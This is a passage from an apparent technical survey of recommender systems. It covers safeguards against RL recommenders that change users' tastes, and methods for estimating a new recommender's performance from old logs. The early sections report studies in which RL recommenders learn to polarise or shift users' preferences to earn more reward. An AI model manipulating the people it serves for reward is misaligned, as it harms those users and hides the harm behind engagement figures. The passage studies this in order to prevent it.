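The most direct safeguard is to count rewards over a period too short for the recommender to gain from changing a user's tastes. YouTube's recommender counted rewards over a few hours, so it could not gain from a change that took weeks. But heavy users watch many videos in a few hours, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's system needed only 30 recommendations to polarise its users and gain reward from doing so.

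A short horizon also gives up some of the long-term planning that RL is meant to provide. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave after the first item they dislike. Items in category 1 please the first type 95% of the time and the second type 10%. Items in category 2 please them 79% and 81% of the time. A one-step recommender always picks category 2, which has the higher average, and users enjoy about four items each before they leave. Always picking category 1 raises that number to 9.55. The paper proves that, in other cases, planning can beat the one-step choice by an arbitrarily large factor.

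The example also shows a harm that a penalty on drift would not detect, because no user's preferences change. The planner more than doubles the average by giving users of the first type 19 good items each, while nine in ten users of the second type leave after a single item.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest splitting the system, using a one-step model to represent the user's interests and RL only for the interests of others, such as creators. However, creators' income also depends on what users like, so an RL model that serves creators could also be rewarded for changing users' tastes.

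### Penalising drift

Penalties allow a longer horizon but require the service to estimate how users' tastes change, which it cannot observe directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of these changes on 7,500 logged sessions, using only the lists that users saw and what they chose. They then used it to train and score new recommenders. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the total for the harmful one, the RL recommender without a penalty, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised version was 15.15, close to the true figure of 15.52.

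The penalty also needs a baseline, because people's tastes change even without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender as a stand-in for having no recommender, but this is only a rough match because even a random feed influences the people who use it. To measure this baseline, a service would have to give some people only random recommendations for a long time. An occasional random video isn't enough, because it measures only people's present tastes.

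In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the incentive instead of penalising the result. Their method scores later rewards as if the user's tastes had developed as they would have after a default recommendation. If the default in the news example is a calm story, opening with an angry story scores at most 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is less than the 0.8 for opening with a calm one.

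The system may still change users' tastes as a side effect, so the method is safe only if accidental changes are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition "stability" and say that proving it is an open problem. They also point out that, beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the quantity their method maximises, so engineers would have to rely on a model of how people change, as Carroll and colleagues do.

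### When a change of taste is welcome

If a music service keeps suggesting opera and a listener comes to love it, a penalty based on the listener's original tastes would count that change as damage. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem with scoring recommendations against a fixed model of the user. If someone becomes interested in politics on their own, the system would still treat them as uninterested.

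*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) distinguishes harmful from beneficial influence using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. For example, a person may want to watch another clip but wish they didn't want to. On this view, a recommender does harm when it strengthens desires that people reject on reflection, and it can do good by showing them something that makes them rethink who they are. Behaviour alone is poor evidence of which is happening, because people click in both cases. Brown therefore favours recommenders that users can control and that explain their recommendations.

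A service can ask people whether they endorse a change in themselves, but the answer may depend on when it asks. A reader who has become angrier may be glad of it, though the same reader would have been appalled a year earlier. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this mathematically by letting a system's actions change the standard that the person uses to judge them. It compares eight definitions of what the system should aim for, all of which can either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. Because more data will not settle whose judgement counts, whoever designs a penalty has to decide.

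### What it costs to choose a reward and wait for it

Even without any manipulation, an RL recommender is hard to run well. The first difficulty is deciding what to reward. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula for social media, which gives a predicted like 1 point, a comment 3 and a share 10, and subtracts 10 for clickbait. A 5% chance of a share therefore adds as much to a post's score as a 50% chance of a like. If people share posts that make them angry, a one-step recommender with this formula ranks those posts too high. An RL recommender with the same formula may also learn to make people share more of them.

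Services want to reward lasting satisfaction, but the clearest signs of it, such as whether someone still subscribes, arrive late. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward 50 videos later counts for about half a percent of its value. For someone who watches 4,600 videos a month, γ would have to be about 0.99985 for a cancellation a month later to keep half its weight. The system would also have to work out which of those thousands of videos had contributed to the cancellation.

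Live tests have the same difficulty. If 2% of subscribers normally cancel each month, a service needs about 300,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 2.1%.

Engineers at Pinterest get round the delay by using substitute rewards that arrive sooner. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for deeper engagement later in a session, for avoiding patterns of negative engagement, and for getting people to use Pinterest beyond their established interests. Adding predictions of these rewards to the existing ranking improved engagement and retention in live tests. The last reward explicitly encourages people to change what they do. Many users may welcome that, but retention figures don't measure whether they do.

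A longer-term reward can also make a recommender look worse on familiar measures. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a system on the return from a whole session. The system finds slightly fewer of the items users chose than systems trained to predict those choices, but it scores best on estimates of long-term value. Those estimates depend on a separate model of how users react, which the team also has to maintain and check.

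### Unstable training and unfinished policies

RL training can give different results from one run to the next. In Krueger and colleagues' test, the five Q-learning runs differed only in their random starting points, but three ended up mostly cooperating and two mostly defecting. So a company that checks one trained recommender for manipulation learns little about the next one it trains with the same code.

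Large services don't use the methods with the best guarantees. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. The deep version, which uses a neural network and suits large catalogues, has no such guarantee. It might learn a manipulative strategy in one run but not in another.

RL recommenders also improve most from reactions to their own choices, so some users have to receive poor recommendations while the system learns. Starting from a model trained on old logs and testing on a small share of users both reduce this problem. Carroll and colleagues still consider live training risky enough that they recommend training on simulated users instead, even though their user model has errors.

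Published results do not show how much worse the early versions are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the paper on YouTube's REINFORCE recommender contains no learning curve and no comparison of early and late versions. The recommender's live gains were all below 1% of watch time, so even small hidden losses could outweigh its benefit to users.

Ending a bad test may not undo its effects either. If people follow new accounts or pick up new habits during the test, as they did on X, those changes can continue to affect them after they return to the old recommender. Their reactions also stay in the log and can influence the next model.

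### A visible cost and a hidden one

The share of randomised slots limits the direct loss from random recommendations. A service can see that loss in its usual metrics and end it by switching the random items off.

The share of random traffic limits how many dull videos people receive, but it doesn't limit the indirect effects, which depend on what the recommender does with people's reactions. Among people in Luo and colleagues' experiment who saw a celebrity's sleep reminder because of the boost, late-night use was still 22–43% above the control group's average several weeks later. The platform chose those clips deliberately, but a random video could have a similar effect if it revealed an interest and the recommender then showed more videos that matched it.

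Engagement figures can hide the harm from an RL recommender that shifts users' tastes, or even make it look like a gain. An A/B test on engagement would have chosen Carroll and colleagues' most harmful recommender, because it was 31% ahead of the one-step version. After launch, it would have reached every user, and each round of retraining would have treated the shifted tastes as the users' own. The shift might also be negligible on a real service, and engagement figures could not show that either.

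To find out, a service could keep a small group of users on a random or one-step feed for months, then survey them and other users about what they want to see. If a fully random homepage cut daily viewers by 16%, as Zielnicki and colleagues estimate for Netflix, the company would lose about 0.016% of its daily viewers by keeping one user in 1,000 on it, but those users would have a worse homepage throughout the comparison.

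## Estimating a new recommender from old logs, one recommendation at a time

A live test exposes people to an untried recommender, and it is also slow. At the advertising company Criteo, each test usually takes several weeks, and engineers first have to bring the prototype up to production standard, according to *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018).

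Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses an existing log to estimate the reward a target policy would have earned if it, rather than the logging policy, had chosen the items. The simplest case is a single slot, such as one film on a homepage, where the reward depends only on the user and the item, and showing the item doesn't affect later recommendations.

### Why reweighting works

The standard method is inverse propensity scoring (IPS). It multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight, π / π₀, and takes the average:

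V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × r, summed over the n records

To see why this is right on average, take users of one type, x, and let q(x, a) be their expected reward from item a. The logging policy shows them item a with probability π₀(a | x), so the expected contribution of one record is

Σ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × q(x, a) = Σ π(a | x) × q(x, a), summed over all items a

The propensities cancel, leaving the average reward these users would have had under the target policy. Averaging over all types of user gives the policy's value without a model of what people like.

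The propensities cancel only if they are correct and the log has support, meaning that the logging policy sometimes shows every item the target policy would show. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, give the error when support fails. The estimate is too low by

Σ π(a | x) × q(x, a), summed over the items the logging policy never shows

averaged over users. In effect, IPS gives those items a reward of zero. If the target policy would use 20% of its showings on them and people would click 5% of the time, the estimate is a full percentage point too low, however long the log.

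### Few matches and enormous weights

Suppose the logging policy showed a certain film one time in 1,000, the target policy would always show it, and the log has 100,000 records. About 100 records show this film and get a weight of 1,000 each, while the rest get a weight of zero. If people click on the film 5% of the time, about five of those 100 records should have clicks, and the estimated click rate for the target policy is 5 × 1,000 / 100,000, or 5%.

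That is correct on average, but each extra click raises the estimate by one percentage point. The variance of one record's contribution is about 1,000² × 0.00005 = 50, so the standard error is √(50 / 100,000), or 2.2 percentage points. A live test that showed the film 100,000 times would have a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100,000), or 0.07 points. The log would need about 105 million records to be as precise as the live test.

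With so few clicks, the usual confidence interval is also unreliable. It relies on averages following a normal distribution, and *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) warns that this assumption probably fails when the inverse propensities are very large relative to the number of records. In the example, the estimate would be at most 2% or at least 8% about a quarter of the time.

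Analysts can check for this problem by calculating the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is each record's weight. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting any estimate whose effective sample size is less than 1% of the records. Here it is 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%, so the estimate fails.

A log of uniform draws from 1,000 items looks exactly like this. Every item has a propensity of 1/1,000, so any target policy that makes a definite choice for each user has weights of 1,000 when it matches the log and zero when it doesn't. Uniform data removes exposure bias and guarantees support for every item in the pool, but it does nothing to reduce the variance. With K items, the standard error is about

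√(K × g / n)

where g is the target policy's click rate. Ten times as many items require ten times as many records.

An uneven log can give a much more precise estimate for a new recommender that favours films the old system showed often. If the logging policy had shown the film on 30% of visits, the weights would be 3.3 and the standard error 0.13 points. The log would be worse for evaluating policies that favour films the old system rarely showed.

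### Replay

The simplest way to use a uniform log is replay, which Li and colleagues tested against live traffic at Yahoo. The algorithm under test works through the log one visit at a time:

1. The algorithm sees the visitor's details and picks an article.
2. If its pick matches the article that the random draw showed, the evaluator keeps the record, and the algorithm learns from the visitor's reaction.
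3. If the picks differ, the evaluator discards the record and the algorithm learns nothing.
4. At the end, the average reward over the kept records is the estimate.

If the logged article was drawn uniformly from K candidates, it matches the new algorithm's pick with probability 1/K, whatever the visitor and the article. The records that replay keeps therefore have the same distribution as live visits, so replay works even for a bandit that changes its choices as it learns. Getting T matches takes about K × T records, so with 20 articles, 10,000 matches take about 200,000 visits. Replay can also use logs in which articles were drawn with unequal probabilities if the evaluator discards some matches to even them out, but this wastes more data.

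Li and colleagues ran three bandits 100 times each on random halves of a log of over four million visits. The standard deviation of the estimates was about 2.4% of the mean for epsilon-greedy and below 1.5% for the two versions of UCB. Not every learning algorithm is this stable. Suppose one article always gets a click and another never does, and an algorithm picks one of them by coin toss on the first visit and then sticks with it. Its average reward over many runs is 0.5, but any single run gives 0 or 1, however long the log.

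Discarding records also gives the algorithm less time to learn before the articles change. With 20 articles, it learns from only one visit in 20, so an article that stays on the page for ten hours gives it as much experience as half an hour of live traffic. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this "time acceleration". A longer log doesn't help, because the extra records are about different articles. The paper suggests this is probably why an algorithm much like UCB, which ignored all information about visitors, won a contest judged by replay on Yahoo's data. A more personalised algorithm would have needed more visits to learn before the news went stale.

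### Pictures on Netflix

Replay works best when each choice has few options. Basilico (2018) describes one such case in *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*, choosing the picture that advertises a title. Designers supply a set of pictures for each title, and the system picks one for each member and logs the choice in the same way as for the homepage billboard. The replay estimate is the fraction of plays among the showings where a new model would have chosen the same picture. In Basilico's illustration, three showings match and two of them led to plays, so the estimate is 2/3.

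If a title has ten pictures and the system chooses among them uniformly at random, about 10,000 of 100,000 showings will match the new recommender's choice. With a play rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.22 percentage points, a tenth of what it would be with 1,000 options. Basilico still lists the need for a lot of data as a drawback, along with high variance when there are few matches.

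Personalised pictures did better in replay than showing everyone the same picture. They also did well in an A/B test, and Netflix introduced them for its more than 130 million members. But the gains were smaller in the A/B test than in replay, which Basilico attributes to titles competing for attention. A better picture may lead members to play one title instead of another. Replay evaluates each title's picture on a page where the other pictures haven't changed, so it counts the plays that title gains without subtracting the plays other titles lose.

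### Capping and self-normalising

Most recommenders choose from far more than ten options, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce the variance of IPS. The table applies the main methods to the example of 100,000 uniform records and 1,000 films. It also assumes the film is one of 50 documentaries with an average click rate of 3%. The doubly robust and OffCEM rows assume perfect predictions, which is the best case for those methods.

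| Method | What it does | Expected estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | Weights each record by the ratio of the two policies | 5% | 2.24 |
| Capping at 100 | Limits every weight to 100 | 0.5% | 0.22 |
| Self-normalising | Divides by the sum of the weights | about 5% | 2.18 |
| Doubly robust | Predicts clicks, then corrects the predictions with weighted records | 5% | 2.18 |
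| MIPS | Weights genres instead of films | 3% | 0.24 |
| OffCEM | Weights genres and predicts differences within them | 5% | 0.24 |
| Live test | Shows the film 100,000 times | 5% | 0.07 |

Capping, which YouTube's engineers also used in training, makes the estimate stable by making it too low. The error falls on items that the new policy shows much more often than the old one did, and those are usually the changes that engineers want to test. Gilotte and colleagues point out that the bias is small only if the new policy does badly on those items. At Criteo, they could not find a cap that worked. To detect a 1% improvement, they needed a cap below 100 to keep the variance low enough, but one above 10²³ to guarantee a low enough bias. (Each choice at Criteo is a whole ranked list of products, which makes the weights far more extreme than for single items.)

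Self-normalising replaces the number of records with the sum of the weights:

V̂ = Σ w r / Σ w

If the log contains 110 showings of the film instead of the expected 100, plain IPS tends to overestimate by 10%. Dividing by the sum of the weights, rather than by the number of log entries, corrects this. For a uniform log and a policy that doesn't randomize, this gives the same estimate as replay. The correction hardly helps in the example, because most of the noise comes from the small number of clicks. If people clicked 80% of the time, it would reduce the standard error from 8.9 percentage points to 4.0.

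Self-normalising adds a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* reports that it works better than capping in practice. In simulations in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), self-normalising sometimes reduced the error when weights were very large, but in other cases it made little difference or slightly increased the error.

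When the log lacks support, the bias remains, and self-normalising treats the missing items as if they were as good, on average, as the logged ones. This becomes dangerous if engineers search for the policy with the highest estimate. According to *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), a policy can raise its score by moving away from the logged data, because this shrinks the sum of the weights that the formula divides by.

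Gilotte and colleagues combine capping with self-normalising and give an example of how this can go wrong. A shop earns 10 per visit from registered customers, who make up a tenth of visits, and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.9. A new policy raises the figure for registered customers to 12, so the true average becomes 2.1. The new policy mainly changes what registered customers see, so capping removes 30% of their weight and none of the others'. The estimate is

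(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 1.8

and the shop would reject a real improvement. Normalising separately within each group of customers gives the correct 2.1. Gilotte and colleagues also developed a version that makes this correction for every single display, by drawing lists from the new policy to see how much weight the cap removes. They compared the estimates with the results of 39 live A/B tests at Criteo.

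| Estimator | Correlation with live results | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Capped | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 64% |
| Capped and self-normalised | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 33% |
| The same, within groups of similar displays | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 28% |
| The same, for each display | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 16% |

The comparison excluded uncapped estimators because their confidence intervals would have been too wide to support any decision. Even the best of the four estimators predicts live results only moderately well, so it is better suited to screening out poor ideas than to replacing the live test.

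### Predicting the rewards

Another approach avoids weights altogether. Analysts fit a model q̂(x, a) that predicts each user's reward from each item, and average its predictions for the items the target policy would show:

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ π(a | x) × q̂(x, a), summed over all items a for each of the n users

This has low variance, but any bias in the model carries over to the estimate. The model learns mostly from items that the old system showed often, so it may be least accurate for the items the new recommender would add. It would probably underrate item B, the good item with an unlucky start, as the old system did.

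Doubly robust estimation uses weighted records to correct the model, as it does in training:

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [q̂(x, π) + w × (r − q̂(x, a))], summed over the n records

where q̂(x, π) is the model's average prediction for the items the target policy would show. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, show that the bias is the product of two errors, the model's error and the relative error in the propensities. Suppose the true click rate is 5%, the model predicts 6%, and the true propensities are 10% lower than the analysts think. The reward model alone is off by 1 percentage point and IPS by 0.5 points, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.1.

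Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine standard classification datasets. They revealed the outcome of only one randomly chosen label per example. On the dataset with 26 possible labels, the typical error was 0.213 for a simple reward model, 0.049 for IPS and 0.030 for the doubly robust method. The doubly robust method was the most accurate or tied for most accurate on eight of the nine datasets. The reward model beat IPS only on the two smallest datasets, which had a few hundred examples each.

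For clicks, however, the improvement can be tiny. Even a perfect model can predict only that a person has a 5% chance of clicking, not whether they will. The same large weights multiply that remaining uncertainty, so the standard error in the table falls only from 2.24 to 2.18 points. Gilotte and colleagues make the same point about display advertising, where about one showing in 1,000 gets a click. The method helps more when a model can predict much of the variation in the reward. When Dudík and colleagues estimated how often people visited a web portal, the method reduced the error by 13.6% on average compared with IPS.

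### Borrowing evidence from similar items

The weights are large because the log contains so little about each item. Marginalised IPS (MIPS), which Saito and Joachims introduced, pools items that share features. It replaces the probability of showing an item with the probability of showing any item with the same features, e:

w = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π₀)

In the example, the 50 documentaries are a twentieth of the films. If genre is the only feature, the weight therefore falls from 1,000 to 20, and the estimate uses about 5,000 showings instead of 100. The logging policy doesn't need to have shown the film itself, as long as it showed other documentaries.

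This estimate is unbiased only if an item affects the reward entirely through its features. If genre is the only feature, every documentary must be equally good. In the table they aren't, so MIPS gives a precise estimate of 3%, the average for documentaries, for a film whose true rate is 5%. More detailed features, such as the director and cast, reduce the bias, but once they are detailed enough to identify each film, MIPS is the same as ordinary IPS.

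In simulations with 10,000 records, the mean squared error of IPS grew more than 300-fold as the number of items rose from 10 to 5,000. The error of IPS was 1.38 times that of MIPS with 10 items and 12.38 times with 5,000. Saito and Joachims also found that leaving out some relevant features can make MIPS more accurate, because the lower variance can outweigh the extra bias. MIPS was most accurate when they hid 4 of the 20 features that determined the reward.

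They then used 100,000 records from ZOZOTOWN's experiment, with 240 items, to estimate the performance of the shop's adaptive recommender from the random showings. With all four available features, MIPS did about as well as IPS. When a procedure chose which features to keep, MIPS beat IPS in about 80% of the resampled datasets. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of features, and analysts can't easily check from the log whether the features capture everything that matters.

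OffCEM, which Saito, Ren and Joachims (2023) propose in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling*, adds a model of the differences between items in the same cluster:

V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [w_c × (r − f̂(x, a)) + f̂(x, π)], summed over the n records

Here w_c is the target policy's probability of showing anything from the item's cluster, divided by the logging policy's. The model f̂ only has to get the differences within a cluster right. Suppose it predicts a 6.5% click rate for the film and an average of 4.5% for documentaries, when the true rates are 5% and 3%. In the weighted records, documentaries do 1.5 points worse than predicted, and subtracting this from 6.5% gives the correct 5%.

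Saito and colleagues first train the model on pairs of items shown to the same user, so that it learns the differences between them, which determine the bias. They then fit a baseline for each cluster, which affects only the variance. The table gives OffCEM's mean squared error as a percentage of each other method's in their simulations with 3,000 records.

| Compared with | 200 items | 4,000 items |
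|---|---|---|
| IPS | 77% | 8.2% |
| MIPS | 77% | 8.6% |
| Doubly robust | 72% | 11.2% |

MIPS did barely better than IPS here because the features were detailed enough to identify most items. OffCEM also did best on two large collections of labelled documents that the researchers turned into recommendation-like problems, even though they grouped the labels into 100 random clusters.

None of this makes up for the lack of data on individual items. The model still learns the differences between documentaries from the log, and if item B does badly by chance in 20 logged showings, the model will probably place it below its neighbours. The cluster weights correct the model's errors about the cluster as a whole but not about B's place within it. Detecting that error would take thousands of random showings per item, which these methods are meant to avoid.

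### Logs without usable propensities

When a recommender always shows its top choice, every propensity is 1 or 0. Suppose a new recommender would make the same choice as the old one on 70% of visits, and both have a true click rate of 5% on every kind of visit. IPS gives the new one 3.5%, because it counts every changed recommendation as no click. Self-normalising gives 5%, but only by leaving out the 30% of visits where the two recommenders differ, and the log contains no evidence about how the new choices would do on those visits. Pooling items by genre doesn't solve this either, since a system that always shows a given user the same film also always shows that user the same genre.

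A reward model will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating. The same is true of estimates that use propensities like those YouTube's engineers inferred for systems that never randomised.

When the old system randomised but nobody recorded the probabilities, analysts can estimate them. If their estimates are half the true probabilities, the weights double, and so does the IPS estimate. Analysts also have to decide which facts about the user affected the system's choices. *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* (2020) gives an estimator for when they don't know which of many variables matter. Its error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of records N grows, and it was more accurate than existing methods on data from a large advertising company.

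Even recorded propensities can be wrong, for example when a later filter removes some of the items the system drew. With correct propensities and full support, importance weights average 1, so an average far from 1 suggests that one of these conditions fails. In the example of one film in 1,000, the average would normally be between 0.8 and 1.2 even when both conditions hold, so this check would catch only large errors. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* proposes more general tests for logs where the set of candidates changes from one visit to the next.

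### Testing on a recommender's own log

Much recommender research avoids propensities by hiding some of the logged clicks and scoring each model on how well it predicts them, so the logging policy's choices affect the scores. *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) compared this kind of test with one on random data.

They used Yahoo's random news showings and a version of replay. After training a "deployed" recommender on one day of random data, they kept only the next day's showings that matched its choices. This produced the log that the recommender would have collected if it had been running. They then trained new models on 80% of that log and tested them on the other 20%, repeating the experiment ten times. The two serious candidates were BPR and WARP, which both learn to rank clicked articles above others but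 differ in how they pick the others. The scores below measure the quality of the top 20 articles on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the log | BPR's score | WARP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random showings | 0.222 | 0.240 |
| Popularity ranking, top choice only | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| BPR, top choice only | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| WARP, top choice only | 0.804 | 0.802 |
| Popularity ranking with exploration | 0.815 | 0.783 |
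| BPR with exploration | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| WARP with exploration | 0.583 | 0.584 |

WARP did better on random data, but BPR did better on every log from a recommender that always showed its top choice. When the deployed recommender drew articles at random, favouring those with higher scores, WARP regained a slight lead in two of three cases. Jadidinejad and colleagues conclude that tests on a recommender's own log give different results from tests on random data when the recommender does not explore, and that exploration reduces the difference.

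The evidence for a change in ranking is weak. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.03 for random data and ±0.05 to ±0.10 for the other logs, while most of the gaps between BPR and WARP are below 0.02. The difference in score levels is much clearer, with both models scoring more than three times as high on logs from recommenders that did not explore as on random data. Such logs cover far fewer articles, so it is easier to predict which ones people clicked. Each model was also trained and tested on the same kind of log, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of biased training and biased testing. Either way, a high score on an ordinary log is poor evidence that a model can predict what people would like from the whole pool.

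### Large catalogues and small changes

Estimation from logs is hardest for large catalogues. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, explains that as the number of items grows, the log covers less of what each kind of user might see, so reward models must extrapolate further and the variance of IPS rises. Aouali's reward model links items through shared hidden factors. If that assumed structure holds, the policy learned with it approaches the best one given enough data, even if the log lacks full support.

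The thesis is mainly about finding good policies, and it argues that better estimates of a policy's value don't necessarily lead to better policies. With many items, finding the policy with the highest estimated value is harder than making the estimates. On datasets with up to a million items, sophisticated estimators consistently did worse than simpler training objectives that are easier to optimise. A company may therefore want one method for training a recommender and another for evaluating it.

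The codes that some recommenders already give their items, such as OneRec's video codes, could serve as clusters. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (2026) examines whether such codes help with evaluation. *CASP* (2026) accounts for support when choosing between policies for systems that first pick candidates and then rank them.

Estimates from old logs are much more precise when the new recommender differs only slightly from the old one. Suppose an old recommender chooses between two films with equal probability, and a new one would show the better film 60% of the time. The films have click rates of 5.5% and 4.5%, so the new recommender's true advantage is 0.1 percentage points. The importance weights are 1.2 and 0.8. With a log of 100,000 visits, analysts can estimate the advantage as the average of (w − 1) × r, which has a standard error of about 0.014 points. In an A/B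 test that splits 100,000 visits evenly, the standard error is about 0.14 points, and the worse recommender would come out ahead almost a quarter of the time.

The log does better here because both estimates come from the same clicks, so a lucky run of visitors raises both and mostly cancels out of the difference:

variance of the difference = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

In an A/B test, the two groups contain different people, so the covariance is zero. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) reports the same effect in 10,000 simulated comparisons of two fairly similar recommenders. Comparing A/B test averages picked the worse recommender 27.49% of the time, while IPS on the old recommender's log picked it 9.05% of the time. The IPS estimate of the new recommender's own performance was still noisier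 than the A/B test's estimate.

Konishi and colleagues use this to improve A/B tests. They define an imaginary recommender between the two being tested, estimate how each real one compares with it by reweighting shared data, and add the two differences. On records from a video service, this method matched the error rate of existing methods with half as much test data. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) also uses the overlap between two policies to reduce variance. These gains depend on both recommenders randomising their choices and recording the probabilities. They also shrink as the two recommenders become less alike, so a company can use its logs to evaluate a minor adjustment much more reliably than a new recommender that would show items the old one rarely did.

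## Why lists and long sessions make evaluation harder

Most recommenders fill a whole page or feed, and each page can affect what the user does next. Estimating a new policy's performance from old logs therefore requires far more data or stronger assumptions about how people behave.

### Lists that the log never contains

With 1,000 items, there are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 possible pages of five, or about 10¹⁵. If a service showed 100 million random pages, the chance that any of them was the exact page a new policy would choose for a given user would be about one in ten million. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) deals with the case in which the reward depends only on which items are on the page, not on their order. The 120 orders of the same five items then count as one page, but that still leaves about 8 × 10¹² different pages. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) applied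 to whole pages is useless here unless the new policy is very similar to the one that collected the data.

Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, avoid the need for an exact match. They assume that each item adds a certain amount to the page's reward, which can depend on the user and the slot but not on the other items. If the old policy fills each slot independently, a logged page gets the weight

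W = 1 + Σ (w_j − 1), summed over the slots j

where w_j is the importance weight of the item in slot j. The estimate is then the average reward of the logged pages plus, for each slot, the extra reward of pages that had the new policy's item there.

Suppose 10% of random pages get a click, and putting the new policy's item in any one slot raises that to 12%. The method adds two percentage points for each of the five slots and predicts a click rate of 20% for the new policy. To estimate each addition, it needs only pages that match the new policy in that slot, about one in 1,000. Five million random pages would give a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, while IPS would need more than 10¹⁸ pages for the same precision.

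The prediction fails if the items affect one another. If all five are cooking videos that compete for the same viewer, the true rate might be 13%. More data would only bring the estimate closer to 20%.

In 40 simulated set-ups based on rated search results, this method always beat a normalised version of IPS. It was biased, as expected, for a quality measure that gives a document less credit when the documents above it are good. It also beat IPS on logs from a real search engine, even though the two measures of user satisfaction broke its assumption. The search engine test was fairly easy, because each page showed five results from at most eight candidates, and Swaminathan and colleagues let the new policy choose only pages that were in the log.

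### Users who read from the top

When the log records a reaction to each item, analysts can weight the reactions separately. The simplest method multiplies each reaction by its own item's weight, which assumes that a reaction depends only on the item and its position. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (McInerney, Brost and colleagues, 2020) shows why this assumption is doubtful for music. Listeners to a streaming service skipped 41% of tracks overall, but 78% of tracks that came right after a skip and 21% of the others.

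Suppose a new policy changes only the first track and cuts its skip rate from 41% to 31%. If skipping one track makes listeners more likely to skip the next, the second track's skip rate also falls, by 5.7 percentage points. Independent weighting misses this gain because the second track hasn't changed. But skips could also follow one another because impatient listeners skip everything, in which case a better first track would not help the second. The skip rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

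McInerney and colleagues propose weighting each reaction by the product of the weights for that item and all the items before it. This assumes that people go through the list from the top, so later items can't affect earlier reactions. When the product leaves too little usable data, the method drops the earliest weights, which assumes that much earlier items no longer affect the reaction.

They checked these methods against a six-week live test of four ways to shuffle 15 popular playlists, with about a million users for each. They used five million sessions from the uniformly random shuffle to predict the results of all four.

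| | Unskipped tracks in the first ten | Listening time per session |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, weighting whole lists | 1.893 | 303.0 s |
| Typical error, weighting items independently | 0.263 | 63.2 s |
| Typical error, reading from the top | 0.194 | 43.3 s |
| Live gap between best and worst shuffle | 0.23 | 36.2 s |

The method that assumes users read from the top did best, but its typical error in predicting listening time was larger than the difference between the best and worst shuffles. An error that affected all four predictions equally would cancel out when comparing them, but these figures don't show whether the method ranked the shuffles correctly. More data hardly improved independent weighting, which suggests that its error came from its assumption.

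People read lists in different ways. Kiyohara (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior*, lets the assumption about how people read a list vary with the user and the context. Iguchi and Kishimoto (2026), in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior*, add a reward model, as doubly robust methods do for single items. They compared the approaches on simulated users with mixed habits.

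| What a reaction is assumed to depend on | Squared bias, 8 items | Variance, 8 items | Mean squared error, 14 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 0.0001 | 1.423 | 797 |
| Its own item | 7.836 | 0.0008 | 18.0 |
| Its own item and those above | 1.597 | 0.098 | 52.9 |
| Varies by user | 1.205 | 0.151 | 10.6 |
| Varies by user, with a reward model | 0.006 | 0.100 | 6.6 |

With eight items and 32,000 logged lists, weighting whole lists had a lower total error than either fixed assumption, so a wrong assumption can do more harm than the noise it removes. With 14 items and 8,000 lists, the noise was far worse. The adaptive methods are provably unbiased only if the log records which items influenced each reaction. Ordinary logs don't, so Iguchi and Kishimoto had to learn this from the data. They say their method still needs testing on real logs.

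### Pages made of rows

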